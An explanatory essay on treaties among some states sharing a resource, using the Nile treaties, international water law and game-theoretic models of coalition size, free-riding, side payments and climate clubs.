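# Agreements among some of the states that share a resource: legitimacy, compliance and free-riding

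## What a partial agreement is and how to judge one

In November 1959 Sudan and Egypt, which was then joined with Syria in the United Arab Republic, signed a treaty that divided the Nile's water between them. *The 1959 Agreement "for the Full Utilization of the Nile Waters"*, by the Nile researcher Mekdelawit Messay Deribe, reports that Egypt took 55.5 billion cubic metres a year and Sudan 18.5 billion, and that these shares, together with an allowance for evaporation behind the Aswan High Dam, used up the river's whole annual flow. Ethiopia and the other lands upstream, where the water rises, had no part in the treaty and received no share.

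A *partial agreement* is a treaty that binds some, but not all, of the states that use or control a shared resource. The states it binds are its *members*. An *outsider* uses or controls the resource, or is affected by what members do to it, but has no obligations under the agreement. A *riparian* is a state through which a shared river flows or whose border it forms, and a *basin-wide treaty* has every riparian as a member.

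Basin-wide treaties are the exception. Of the 1,084 watercourse agreements from 1945 to 2007 that Zawahri, Dinar and Nigatu counted, only 195 (18%) included every riparian state, according to *Do the rights and duties established by the Convention apply exclusively* in the UN Watercourses Convention Online User's Guide. Most of the rest had two members. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts treaties, gives practical reasons for this in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1994). A few states reach agreement more easily than many, the branches of a large river can differ from one another as much as separate rivers do, and some problems interest only the two states on whose border they arise. The Commission also saw a danger that a few states on a river with many riparians could take a disproportionate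 share of its benefits.

### Why a state is outside

Some states refuse to join an agreement. On 14 May 2010 Rwanda, Ethiopia, Uganda and Tanzania signed a new treaty on sharing the Nile despite strong opposition from Egypt and Sudan, according to Capital FM's *Four African states sign new Nile treaty* (2010). Deribe writes that Egypt and Sudan had taken part in the talks for 13 years and stayed out because the other states would not let one clause protect "current uses and rights".

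Other states are never invited. Egypt and Sudan settled without Ethiopia, which was an independent country in 1959. In June of that year, a British minister had told the House of Commons that any long-term settlement would have to take Ethiopia's interest fully into account (Hansard, 1959).

Tanganyika, Uganda and Kenya could not have been invited, because they were still under British rule and not yet states. The same minister expected the two main users to agree first and a conference of all the riparians to follow, with Britain speaking for its East African territories. Three days after the signing, the government welcomed the deal and repeated that hope (Hansard, 1959). Tanganyika became independent in 1961, after other governments had shared out the river.

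The reason for a state's absence affects the strength of its complaint and the remedy. A government that walked out of a fair negotiation has a weaker complaint than one that was never consulted, though refusal can be reasonable when the terms are bad. Better terms may persuade a state that refused to join, but they don't help one that was excluded from the negotiations. A state that does not exist yet is protected only if the treaty lets newcomers join and renegotiates the shares when they do. In practice, refusal and exclusion can be hard to tell apart, since a government may decline an invitation that it considers a formality.

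### Kinds of shared resource

How a state outside an agreement can affect it, or be harmed by it, depends on the resource. Economists classify resources by whether one state's use leaves less for the others and whether anyone can keep a user out.

| | One state's use leaves less for the others | One state's use takes nothing from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can easily keep a user out | Common-pool resource: fish on the high seas, an aquifer under several states | Public good: the ozone layer as a shield against ultraviolet light |
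| Somebody can keep users out | Private good: a mineral deposit inside one state | Club good: flood warnings that go only to subscribing states |

The same resource can belong in two cells. The ozone layer's protection is a public good because everyone benefits from it without using it up. But the layer can withstand only a limited amount of the chemicals that destroy it, and each state's emissions use up part of that amount, so its capacity to withstand them is a common pool.

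*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Outsiders can do this by not joining the agreement, and members can do it by cheating. It occurs in the cases in the upper row of the table, where nobody can exclude the free-rider. It does extra damage in a common pool, because outsiders can catch the fish that members leave in the water. *Leakage* occurs when members restrict an activity and it shifts to outsiders as a result. It can also happen through markets, as when a factory moves to an outsider's territory to escape the members' rules.

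All users of an ocean fishery can reach the same stock, and each boat's catch leaves less for every other boat. On a river, position matters. A state with a dam can hold water back from the states below it, which have no such power over the states above. Pollution also flows downstream. A few effects run the other way: a dam near the mouth stops migrating fish, and a long-established use downstream gives its government an argument against new uses upstream. So one can tell little about a river treaty from the number of members alone. If two upstream states agree to stop polluting, the state below benefits whether or not it joins, and it cannot undo their work. But two downstream states that agree on how to share the water still depend on what non-members upstream do. The quotas in the 1959 treaty, for example, can hold only if the other nine riparians consume none of the water, as Deribe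 points out.

The Nile also shows that a state outside an agreement can refuse to limit its use of a resource without being a free-rider. Some partial agreements limit their members' use to protect the resource. Outsiders benefit from these limits, so members worry that too many states will stay outside. Other agreements divide the resource among the members, and outsiders stand to lose. Ethiopia is not benefiting from Egyptian and Sudanese restraint when it builds a dam, because the 1959 treaty required no restraint for Ethiopia's benefit. Many agreements both protect and divide the resource, so judging one involves asking who loses when some states are left out or stay out.

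### Participation, depth, compliance and effectiveness

*Participation* is the share of the relevant states that an agreement binds or, more usefully, the share of total use that its members account for. *Compliance* is behaviour by members that matches what the agreement requires. *Depth* is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, and *effectiveness* is the change in behaviour or in the resource that the agreement caused. People often treat success on one of these measures as success on all of them.

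Suppose three states each take 80 tonnes of fish a year from a lake, and two of them sign a treaty that caps each member's annual catch at 100 tonnes. Both comply fully by continuing to catch 80 tonnes. The treaty has no effect because it has no depth, meaning that it doesn't require them to catch less than they already do.

If the cap is now set at 50 tonnes per member and the two members catch 60 each, neither complies, yet the total catch falls by 40 tonnes. If both members instead keep to 50 but the outsider, with more fish within reach, raises its catch from 80 to 125, the outsider takes 45 of the 60 tonnes the members gave up. Leakage is 75%, and the total catch falls by only 15 tonnes even though both members complied.

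These calculations assume that every state would have gone on catching 80 tonnes without a treaty. If high fuel prices would have kept boats in port and cut the members' catches to 60 tonnes anyway, then the treaty did not cause the reduction by the members who caught 60. Effectiveness is much harder to measure than compliance because it depends on what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody observed. For the same reason, a high compliance rate is poor evidence that a treaty works, especially because governments readily sign treaties that require little change from them.

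Deeper treaties tend to attract fewer states, because demanding more gives more states a reason to stay away. Negotiators commonly use two devices to counter this. A *minimum participation rule* brings an agreement into force only once a set number or share of states has joined, so that no state has to restrain itself alone. A *side payment* is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives for joining or complying. Game theorists ask whether such devices can produce a *stable coalition*, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

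### Two senses of legitimacy

States outside an agreement may see it as an imposition even if it is deep, well kept and effective. Their objection concerns its legitimacy, which can mean two things. *Normative legitimacy* is an institution's right to make rules, judged by moral or political standards. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief among governments or publics that the institution has that right. Researchers can study this belief through surveys and diplomatic records, but establishing the right itself requires an argument. The two can differ, since a public may defer to a rule-maker that has no good claim to its obedience or defy one that has a strong claim.

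Governments have judged the 1959 treaty very differently. In a letter from that year held by the World Bank (1959), Sudan's government described the treaty as comprehensive and as providing for the interests of other riparians if and when they arose. In June 2020, Ethiopia's foreign minister called it an "invalid and unfair deal", as quoted in The EastAfrican's *Ethiopia, Egypt trade words over Nile sharing treaty*. Both governments had water at stake. Their statements are good evidence of what each was prepared to assert, but they do not show whether two states had the right to divide the river.

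The grounds of legitimacy vary too. A rule may gain acceptance through *fair procedure*, because the people or states it affects had a say in making it, or through *good results*, because it solves the problem and spreads the gains and burdens tolerably. Deribe's case against the treaty draws on both grounds, since the two signatories did not consult the other riparians and left them no water. Fixing one fault would not have fixed the other, because Egypt and Sudan could have heard every upstream government and still kept all the water. An agreement can also produce good results without a fair procedure, as when two states secretly agree to clean up a river and benefit a downstream state that had no say.

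Consent can justify much of a partial agreement to its members. Outsiders did not consent, so members have to justify the agreement to them on other grounds, for example that it leaves outsiders no worse off, that they had a hearing, or that they may still join on fair terms.

### What the law of treaties gives an outsider

International law also begins from consent. Under Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a state that is not party to it, without that state's consent. The commentary *Article 34* treats this rule as the negative side of the parties' duty to perform and derives it from the sovereignty and independence of states. Brookings' *The limits of the new Nile Agreement* reports that Kenya,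 Tanzania, Uganda and Ethiopia have similarly argued that the Nile treaties of 1929 and 1959 do not bind them because they were never parties.

A state outside an agreement must expressly accept a burden, but the law presumes that it assents to a benefit. Suppose states A and B agree that C must leave a tenth of a river untouched. Under Article 35, C is bound only if A and B meant the clause to oblige it and C expressly accepts the obligation in writing. If A and B instead agree that C may draw a tenth of the river, and mean to give it a right, C's silence counts as assent under Article 36. The right is less secure than the obligation, however. Under Article 37, changing C's obligation requires the consent of all three states, unless they had agreed otherwise. A and B can withdraw C's right without its consent, unless it can be shown that they meant the right to last until C agreed to give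 it up.

Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become binding on third states as *customary international law*, the body of rules that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. In river law, a strong candidate is *equitable utilization*, the principle that every riparian may use a reasonable and equitable share of the river and must not deprive the others of theirs. The International Law Commission surveyed treaties, disputes and court decisions and found "overwhelming support" for it as a general rule. Members of an agreement and outsiders must therefore respect each other's equitable shares, but the principle does not set specific amounts. The Commission said that an equitable share need not be an equal one, and that its size depends on weighing the circumstances of each case. A quota of 55.5 billion cubic metres therefore binds only the two states that agreed to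 it, and custom does not give an upstream state that rejects the quota a specific amount of its own.

These rules have two limits, one that matters for older treaties and one for weak neighbours. Under its Article 4, the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, and it came into force only in 1980. Anyone who argues about the 1959 treaty therefore has to rely on the older customary rule behind Article 34, which the commentary expresses in a Latin maxim meaning that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. The maxim is roughly right about legal rights and duties, though the commentary adds that the rule is not absolute. It is wrong about physical harm, because two upstream states can halve the flow of a river into a third without placing any legal duty on it.

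### What the Watercourses Convention adds

The *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997) contains rules about agreements that affect other states on the same watercourse. The International Law Commission, which drafted it, illustrated the problem with an imaginary River Styx that forms the border between states A and B and then flows into C. A and B agree that each may divert 40% of the flow. Some of that water drains back into the river, but C still receives 25% less than it otherwise would. The Commission asked whether C should have a chance to join the talks as a prospective party, not whether A and B may make such an agreement.

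The convention permits partial agreements, with conditions. Article 3(4) lets riparians conclude an agreement on a whole river, part of it or a single project, except to the extent that it significantly and adversely affects another riparian's use of the water without that riparian's express consent. Under Article 3(6), an agreement among some riparians does not change the others' rights or obligations under the convention. The UN Watercourses Convention Online User's Guide's *Relationship of the Convention to part of shared watercourse or specific projects* describes this as upholding the Vienna rule on third states. Article 3(6) does little more than that, while the conditions on actual harm in Article 3(4) and on participation in Article 4 go further.

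Under Article 4, every riparian has the right to take part in negotiating an agreement that applies to the entire river, and to become a party to it. If an agreement covers only part of the river, or one project or use, a riparian whose own use it may significantly affect can take part in consultations and, "where appropriate", in good-faith negotiations with a view to becoming a party. This right extends only as far as the effect on that riparian's use. The Commission's 1994 draft went further, giving the affected state a right to negotiate and to become a party without the words "where appropriate".

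The Commission called an effect "significant" if objective evidence can establish it and it really impairs a use of the water. The effect must be more than trivial but need not be substantial, because a higher threshold would burden the outsider before anyone knows what the project will do. Its example of a case below the threshold was the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957. France planned to divert water that flowed on into Spain and to return the full amount before the border. Spain claimed that France could not proceed without Spain's consent. The tribunal found that Spanish users would lose nothing and rejected the claim, reasoning that a requirement of prior agreement would give one state a veto over what another does in its own territory. France did have to negotiate in good faith, and its plan had changed considerably in Spain's favour during the decades of talks, which suggests that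 consultation can benefit a state even when it has no veto.

The convention also has rules on planned works, which apply whether or not a partial agreement exists. Under Article 12, a state planning a dam that may have significant adverse effects on other riparian states must notify them. They ordinarily have six months to reply, and during that time the planning state may not go ahead without their consent unless the matter is of the utmost urgency.

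Articles 3 and 4 give all these protections to a riparian outside the partial agreement only if it is a party to the convention. The International Law Commission's draft defined a "watercourse State" as any state that contains part of an international watercourse, but Article 2(c) of the final text narrows the term to parties. If A and B have joined the convention and C has not, then, as the UN Watercourses Convention Online User's Guide explains, the convention applies only between A and B, and C must rely on customary international law. Joining does not cancel a state's existing agreements, which remain in force under Article 3(1) unless the states concerned agree otherwise.

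Few states have joined the convention. It needed 35 parties to enter into force, which took 17 years, and it came into force on 17 August 2014. Seven more have joined since. The United Nations' status list, *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, showed 42 parties on 23 June 2026. The latest is Botswana, for which the convention took effect on 20 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*. Members are most concentrated in western Europe and West Africa.

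On several contested rivers, the states that joined the convention are those that depend on water from upstream. Viet Nam, at the mouth of the Mekong, is the only party among that river's six riparian states. Iraq and Syria are parties, but Türkiye, upstream of both on the Euphrates, is not. Niger and Nigeria are parties, but Guinea and Mali, upstream of both on the Niger River, are not. One would expect this pattern, because the convention's duties to notify and consult fall mainly on upstream states. There are exceptions, such as Spain, which is a party although it lies upstream of Portugal on the Tagus.

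Neither India nor Pakistan, the two parties to the Indus treaty, is on the list of parties to the 1997 convention. Nor are any of the eleven Nile states named in Addis Standard's *Past agreements on the Nile in view of the Law of Treaty*. A Nile state that objects to a treaty among its neighbours, such as Ethiopia with the 1959 treaty or Egypt with the 2010 one, can invoke customary law and the general rule on third states, but it has no rights under the 1997 convention.

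## Models of who joins and who stays out

No court or police force can make a government join a treaty or keep its word. A treaty that limits its members' use of a shared resource therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that every member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. Since the early 1990s economists have used game theory to work out how large such an agreement can be. An early paper, Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that countries could form stable groups to control pollution but that only a few would join. Another, Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), used two different models and found in both that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

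### Ten states and one choice

Suppose ten identical states border a lake, and each can either keep polluting it or stop. Stopping costs a state 100 and brings a benefit of 30 to every state on the lake, including itself. A state that stops on its own loses 70, so none does. But each state that stops creates a total benefit of 300, and if all ten stop, each gains 200 (ten benefits of 30, minus its own cost of 100). Their combined gain is then 2,000, the most they can achieve together.

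*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) sets out a model in which states decide in two stages. Each state first chooses whether to join an agreement. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. If each member must give up 100 to act, a group of three does nothing because each would receive 90, while a group of four acts because each receives 120.

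| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member that leaves would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | 120 |
| 7 | 110 | 210 | 180 |
| 10 | 200 | (none left) | 270 |

The only stable agreement in which members restrain themselves has four members. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the state that left loses its gain of 20. If a fifth state joins, its gain falls from 120 to 50. In any group larger than four, a member can leave, save 100 and lose only 30, because the others continue to restrain themselves. The four members gain 80 in total and the six outsiders gain 720, so the agreement achieves 800 of a possible 2,000, or 40%.

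Every state would rather be one of the six that stay out, and the model doesn't determine which four join. Perhaps none will. When fewer than three states have joined, one more state joining brings about no restraint, so having no agreement at all is also stable.

If the benefit doubles, so that each state's restraint is worth 60 to every state, two states are enough to make acting worthwhile, since each gives up 100 to receive 120. Once two have joined, the other eight can free-ride on their restraint. The total gain is then 1,000 of the 5,000 possible if all ten joined, so the share achieved falls from 40% to 20%. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett draws the same lesson more generally, and calls it depressing, that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

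The size of the group depends on the assumptions. If states can choose how much to restrain themselves, and each further unit of restraint costs more than the last, Harstad shows that at most three will join, whatever the level of costs and benefits. Members in this model take one another's benefits into account, so a larger group makes deeper cuts, which makes membership more costly. With ten states, his formula implies that three members secure about 12% of the possible gains.

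Real treaties are much larger. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average membership of an international environmental agreement at 25. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. Harstad models this by assuming that members give one another's gains only partial weight when they set their own pledges, as he thinks governments do under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. If they give others' gains half the weight of their own, up to five states will join instead of three, and at a weight of two-ninths all ten will. Each of the ten then restrains itself as much as each of the three did, and the share of possible gains that they realize rises from 12% to about 40%. A modest treaty can therefore achieve more than an ambitious one that deters states from joining. Harstad adds that this advantage disappears if there are few more states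 to attract, or if many would have joined a demanding treaty anyway.

### What the others do when one leaves

The standard model assumes that when a member leaves, the remaining members keep cooperating as well as they can. If the whole agreement collapsed instead, a state that left the group of ten would lose 200 and gain nothing in return, so all ten would stay.

Other economists have modelled an intermediate case, in which governments anticipate the further departures that their own would cause. Suppose that states can leave the lake agreement but not return. If one member left a group of eight, it would gain 210 only if the other seven stayed. Each of them would also do better by leaving, however, and the exits would continue until four remained. The first state to leave would then gain 120, less than the 140 it had as a member. Eight states would therefore stay together and secure 1,600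 of the possible 2,000. The lake can support an agreement of four, eight or ten states, depending on what each government expects the others to do next.

Economists have disagreed about how many states can be expected to join. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) contrasts a pessimistic school, in which only small groups ever sign, with an optimistic one, in which all the countries concerned can form a stable group. Barrett, one of the pessimists, objects that some optimistic results rely on punishments that nobody would have an interest in carrying out, or on promises never to withdraw. The lake example supports his objection. When one state leaves the group of ten, the other nine can still gain 170 each by continuing to cooperate, so a threat to stop is hard to believe.

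### Cheating after joining

A state that has joined can still be tempted to cheat. Suppose that all ten states on the lake are members, that each chooses every year whether to cheat, and that if any state does, all of them permanently stop restraining themselves. An honest member gains 200 a year. A cheat gains 270 in the year it cheats, because the nine others still restrain themselves, and nothing after that. If a government values a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit this year, honesty is worth 200/(1 − *d*) in total. This exceeds 270 when *d* is about 0.26 or more, a condition that even a rather short-sighted government would meet.

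In the group of four, an honest member gains 20 a year, while a cheat gains 90 once, so a member complies only if *d* is at least 0.78. A large agreement is therefore harder to form than a small one, but its members have more reason to comply because each would lose more if it collapsed. Harstad finds the same when the amount of restraint is fixed. When the group chooses the amount of restraint, however, a larger group makes deeper cuts as well as larger gains, and the threshold for *d* in his model is 0.5 at any size.

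Poor monitoring makes compliance harder. If the others detect cheating only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.41 in the group of ten and from 0.78 to 0.88 in the group of four.

Judging by these figures, patient governments could sustain almost any agreement. Game theorists have proved general results like this, known as *folk theorems*, for players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Barrett argues that the theorems are a poor guide to treaties because they assume the parties cannot renegotiate. The punishment in the example costs each honest member 200 a year. Once the cheating is over, all ten states would gain from forgiving it and starting again, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

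Two states can get round this. Suppose each state's restraint costs it 100 and brings 60 to each of the two, so that both gain 20 a year when both restrain. If one cheats, it can make amends by restraining itself alone for a year. The injured state gains 60 that year instead of 20, so it has no reason to waive the penalty, and a patient cheat will accept a loss of 40 to restore cooperation. This doesn't work with ten states. Suppose each state's restraint now brings 30 to each of the ten, so that each gains 200 a year when all restrain. If the nine injured states all suspended their restraint while the cheat made amends, each would gain only 30 that year, so they would rather forgive. If only a few suspended it, the injured states would lose less, but the punishment would also deter less. Barrett concludes that with three or more states it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty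 that sustains full cooperation.

Barrett and Harstad differ on whether joining or complying is the harder problem. Barrett reasons that the worst a member can credibly do is behave like an outsider, so a punishment strong enough to stop states from leaving will also stop them from cheating. Harstad points out that when a state openly declines to join, the others immediately do less, whereas a state that cheats benefits from their full restraint until they notice. In the group of four, a state that stays out gains nothing and one that cheats gains 90. Which problem is harder therefore depends largely on how quickly members detect cheating and respond. This varies with the resource, since a new dam is easier to see than an unreported catch.

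### Rules, payments and penalties

In theory, a minimum participation rule can bring every state into a treaty, provided that members are willing to enforce it against themselves. If the lake treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined, a state that refuses gains nothing and a state that joins gains 200, so all of them join. A threshold of seven yields seven members who gain 110 each and three outsiders who gain 210 each, for a total of 1,400. But if nine states have joined a treaty that requires ten, and the tenth refuses, the nine must each give up 170 to respect the rule. They would be tempted to waive it, and a tenth state that foresees this can stay out in the hope of gaining 270. The treaty must also lapse if membership later falls below the threshold, or states could bring it into force and then leave.

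Side payments look affordable too. If four states are already members, a fifth loses 70 by joining, but its restraint brings the original four a total of 120, so they can pay it 70 and still gain. The same is true of every further state, so the four could pay the other six a total of 420 to join. Each of the four would then gain 95 instead of 20, and each of the other six would gain 270.

However, the four original members would also rather be outside. After the fifth state has joined, any of them can leave and gain 120, since four states still restrain themselves. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) reported that payments out of the members' own gains could enlarge an agreement, even to include every country, but that this required some form of commitment. In the lake example, the four would have to bind themselves to stay, and it isn't obvious why any state would volunteer when states that hold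 back receive nearly three times as much. In *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro (1998) later judged an agreement signed by all countries quite unlikely, even with payments and negotiations that link several issues.

A large enough penalty on outsiders can keep members in and induce other states to join. A member that leaves a group of five or more saves 100 and loses 30, so a penalty above 70 makes staying the better choice. The same penalty induces outsiders to join once four states have joined, and nobody pays it when all ten are in. If the benefit of each state's restraint is 60 instead of 30, a penalty above 40 is enough. This result can seem to contradict Barrett's point about large gains because it holds the amount of restraint fixed. If a more valuable resource leads members to demand deeper cuts, the cost of joining rises and so does the penalty needed.

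The members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Barrett notes that trade sanctions, the most likely instrument, can hurt the states that impose them as well as their targets. He thinks the threat to restrict trade with outsiders was credible in the ozone treaty mainly because members feared leakage. He also argues that sanctions are fair only against free-riders, and some outsiders are not free-riders because they have no interest in the protection they would have to help provide. Members can partly answer this objection by also paying poorer states' costs of complying.

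### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of a penalty with realistic numbers is Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price per ton of carbon dioxide emitted, which each may impose through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Many earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus rejects this as complicated and too weak to induce states to join, since most of a country's emissions come from goods it never exports.

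He divided the world into 15 regions, estimated each one's emissions, damages, abatement costs and trade, and looked for stable groups under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. A group was stable only if no set of regions, acting singly or together, could do better by changing sides. That is a stricter test than the one in the lake example, where only one state moves at a time. Some of the results were:

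| Target carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 |
| $100 | 10%, the highest tested | Not all |

With a target carbon price of $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains. With a target of $100, most regions preferred to pay a moderate tariff rather than make the deeper emissions cuts, and the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. Nordhaus explains that a higher target makes joining more expensive while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. He also ran the model without a tariff, starting from the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and that group broke up in every simulation.

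He calculates the United States' incentive to join when the other high-income countries are already in the club and the target is $25. Without a tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it gains $44.1 billion. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders. Most of the incentive in this example is therefore a gain at outsiders' expense, which shrinks as they join.

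The club also depends on outsiders not retaliating, which Nordhaus assumes. He proposes amending international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but governments that expect to face the tariffs would have little reason to approve the amendment. Without it, they could impose their own tariffs and reduce members' gains. A small club would be most exposed because its members would do more of their trade with outsiders. It might then fail before it grew large enough to work, even if it would have been stable at full size.

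Nordhaus and Barrett also make different assumptions about what a tariff costs the state that imposes it. Nordhaus relies on estimates that a small uniform tariff benefits the importing country by lowering the prices it pays foreign sellers. Members would then have their own reason to enforce the penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The legitimacy problem remains even if the tariff estimates are right, because members would be using their market power to make others accept terms the members had set.

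Nordhaus offers his results as an extended example, not as a proposal for a treaty, and warns of the danger to the world trading system. He found that every region would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no club, and that even regions outside it would gain as long as the tariff was low. But in 12% of the cases he examined, a region was worse off than with no cooperation. This happened most often to South Africa and a group of Eurasian states, whose economies emit a lot of carbon relative to their output.

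### Unequal states and the length of treaties

In a simple version of Nordhaus's model, larger countries set higher carbon prices when there is no treaty. Each sets its price in proportion to its share of the world economy, because it counts only the damage it suffers itself. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, the average price would be 10% of the price that is best for the world as a whole. With the actual distribution of national incomes, it would be about 12%. A resource with two or three dominant users would be better protected even without a treaty, since each user would bear much of the harm it caused.

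Inequality also affects who joins. Suppose that five of the ten lake states gain 45 from each act of restraint and the other five gain 15, so the total benefit of each act is still 300. Three of the high-benefit states now form a stable group and gain 35 each. No low-benefit state will join them, because even if the other nine states all joined, it would gain 50 by joining and 135 by staying out. The agreement produces a total gain of 600 out of a possible 2,000, compared with 800 when the states were identical.

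Payments are more promising here, because it is clear who should pay whom. A low-benefit state needs a payment of 85 to restrain itself, and its restraint is worth 135 to the three members. However, the research Harstad reviews is mixed. Differences between countries often make agreements smaller, and one study found that payments were necessary for a large agreement when the differences were great. Another found that payments could increase emissions. Nordhaus leaves payments out of his model because they reopen the question of who gets what. For example, if three states share 300 equally and a majority can change the terms, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a majority can overturn any other division in the same way.

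How long a treaty lasts can also affect who joins it. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012; final version 2016) models countries that both pollute and invest in clean technology. Their treaty limits pollution but leaves investment to each country, as climate treaties generally do. A country that has invested heavily can cut pollution further at low cost, so the others will expect it to make larger cuts in the next round of negotiations. Countries anticipate this and invest too little when a new round is near, which economists call a *hold-up problem*. A long treaty reduces the problem by postponing the next round.

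The hold-up problem encourages participation. If every expected member joins, the group signs a long treaty and invests well. If one state stays out, the rest may prefer a short treaty so that they can bring it in at the next round. Until then they invest little and pollute more, which harms the state that stayed out and so gives it a reason to join from the start. The threat of a short treaty is credible because signing one is in the remaining members' own interest.

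The agreement's maximum size depends on how fast the cost of investing rises compared with the cost of using less energy. If each country gives the next period a weight of 0.9, the formulas in Harstad's review allow up to 21 members when the two costs rise equally fast, but only four when the cost of investing rises twice as fast. The result also depends on the order of decisions. Harstad reports that when later authors changed that order, the hold-up problem disappeared even under short treaties, and the group shrank again. The model therefore identifies an advantage of long treaties but does not show that lengthening a treaty will generally bring in more states.

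### Sharing a river

Every state's restraint helps all the others equally on the lake, but water that a state releases on a river reaches only the states downstream, and each of them can take some before the next. In *Sharing a river*, Ambec and Sprumont (2002) asked how states in a line along a river should divide the water, and what they should pay one another, when each values both water and money.

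Three states share a river, with A upstream, B in the middle and C at the mouth. Four units of water rise in A. Each unit is worth 1 to A, 1.5 to B and 3 to C, so the best plan is for A and B to let all of it flow to C. This raises the water's total value from 4 to 12, and the states must then decide how to share the 12.

Ambec and Sprumont set two limits on a fair division. No group of states should get less than it could secure with the water it controls, and no group should get more than it could have if the other states were not there. Both limits are 4 for A, so it gets 4. Both are 6 for A and B together, which they reach by using the water in B, so B gets 2. C keeps the remaining 6 after paying 4 to A and 2 to B. Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, connect the two limits with opposing legal doctrines. One allows a state to do as it likes with water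 in its territory, and the other entitles a state to the full natural flow from upstream.

Now suppose A and C sign a treaty without B. A releases the four units, and B, which has promised nothing, can take them all and gain 6. To receive the water, C must pay B at least 6, and it must also pay A at least 4 for giving the water up. The water is worth 12 to C, so C is left with at most 2. B gets at least 6 by staying outside the agreement, compared with 2 under the division that Ambec and Sprumont recommend.

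B has this power only once A has released the water. If A waits until both downstream states have signed, B has nothing to take, so it does better to sign and accept a share of 2. On a river like this one, the order in which states commit can matter as much as how many commit. The outcome also depends on which states stay out. If B and C sign without A, they can divide only the water that A releases, as Egypt and Sudan do under the 1959 Nile treaty.

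So far, B could always use more water. Ambec and Ehlers (2008), in *Sharing a river among satiable agents*, examined states that can use only a limited amount. If B can use only one unit, a treaty between A and C works fairly well without B, because three units reach C. They are worth 9 there, which leaves 5 after A receives its 4. But it becomes harder to satisfy everyone, because what a group can gain now depends on how outsiders behave. The division of 4, 2 and 6 from the first example still works if each group expects the states outside it to take what they want. If each group instead expects them to go on cooperating, it may demand more than a basin-wide agreement can give, and there may be no division that every group accepts.

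A river treaty with fixed payments is also vulnerable to drought. In a dry year with only two units, C's water is worth 6, which is what it owes A and B. In a drier year, C would do better to stop paying. Linking the payments to the flow would remove that incentive, but the upstream states would then bear part of the loss.

### How states' efforts combine

Barrett distinguishes public goods by how the efforts of individual states combine to produce them, which matters a great deal for partial agreements. Some goods depend on *total effort*. Limiting climate change is the usual example, and a clean lake is another. Each state's restraint adds to the result, so an agreement among four states achieves something and an agreement among eight achieves more.

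Some goods depend on the *weakest participant*. A disease, for example, is eradicated only when the last country has eliminated it. Suppose that each of the ten states must pay 100, and that each receives 300 if all of them act and nothing otherwise. No state has a reason to free-ride, because it would lose its own benefit. But an agreement among nine is worthless if the tenth cannot or will not act. With its cooperation, the nine would together gain 1,800 after paying their own costs, so they can easily afford to pay the tenth state's costs too. A poor or badly governed outsider may need help more than a penalty.

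Other goods need only *one best effort*, such as a single mission to deflect an asteroid. If the mission costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of the ten states, four of them can share the cost and gain 5 each, while the six outsiders pay nothing and gain 30 each. The total gain is 200, the most the ten states could gain together. Here a partial agreement is as effective as a universal one, and the remaining objections are about who paid and who decided.

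*Mutual restraint* means that states refrain from doing something, such as testing or acquiring a weapon. Each may be content to hold back as long as its rivals do, but one capable outsider can make restraint unattractive to the members, as may happen in an arms race or an AI race. The number of members then matters less than whether the agreement includes the states whose behaviour the others fear. A treaty that binds the two strongest states may therefore last longer than one that binds nine weak states and omits a strong one.

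All these models leave out much of what governments consider in deciding whether to join. They treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows the costs and benefits and cares only about its own. Harstad sets aside altruism, reciprocity and domestic politics, and Nordhaus ignores ideology and short-sightedness. Most of the models allow only one agreement at a time, although states often form several. Nordhaus notes that ten identical countries in his simple model would form five separate pairs, doubling the average carbon price to a fifth of the best level.

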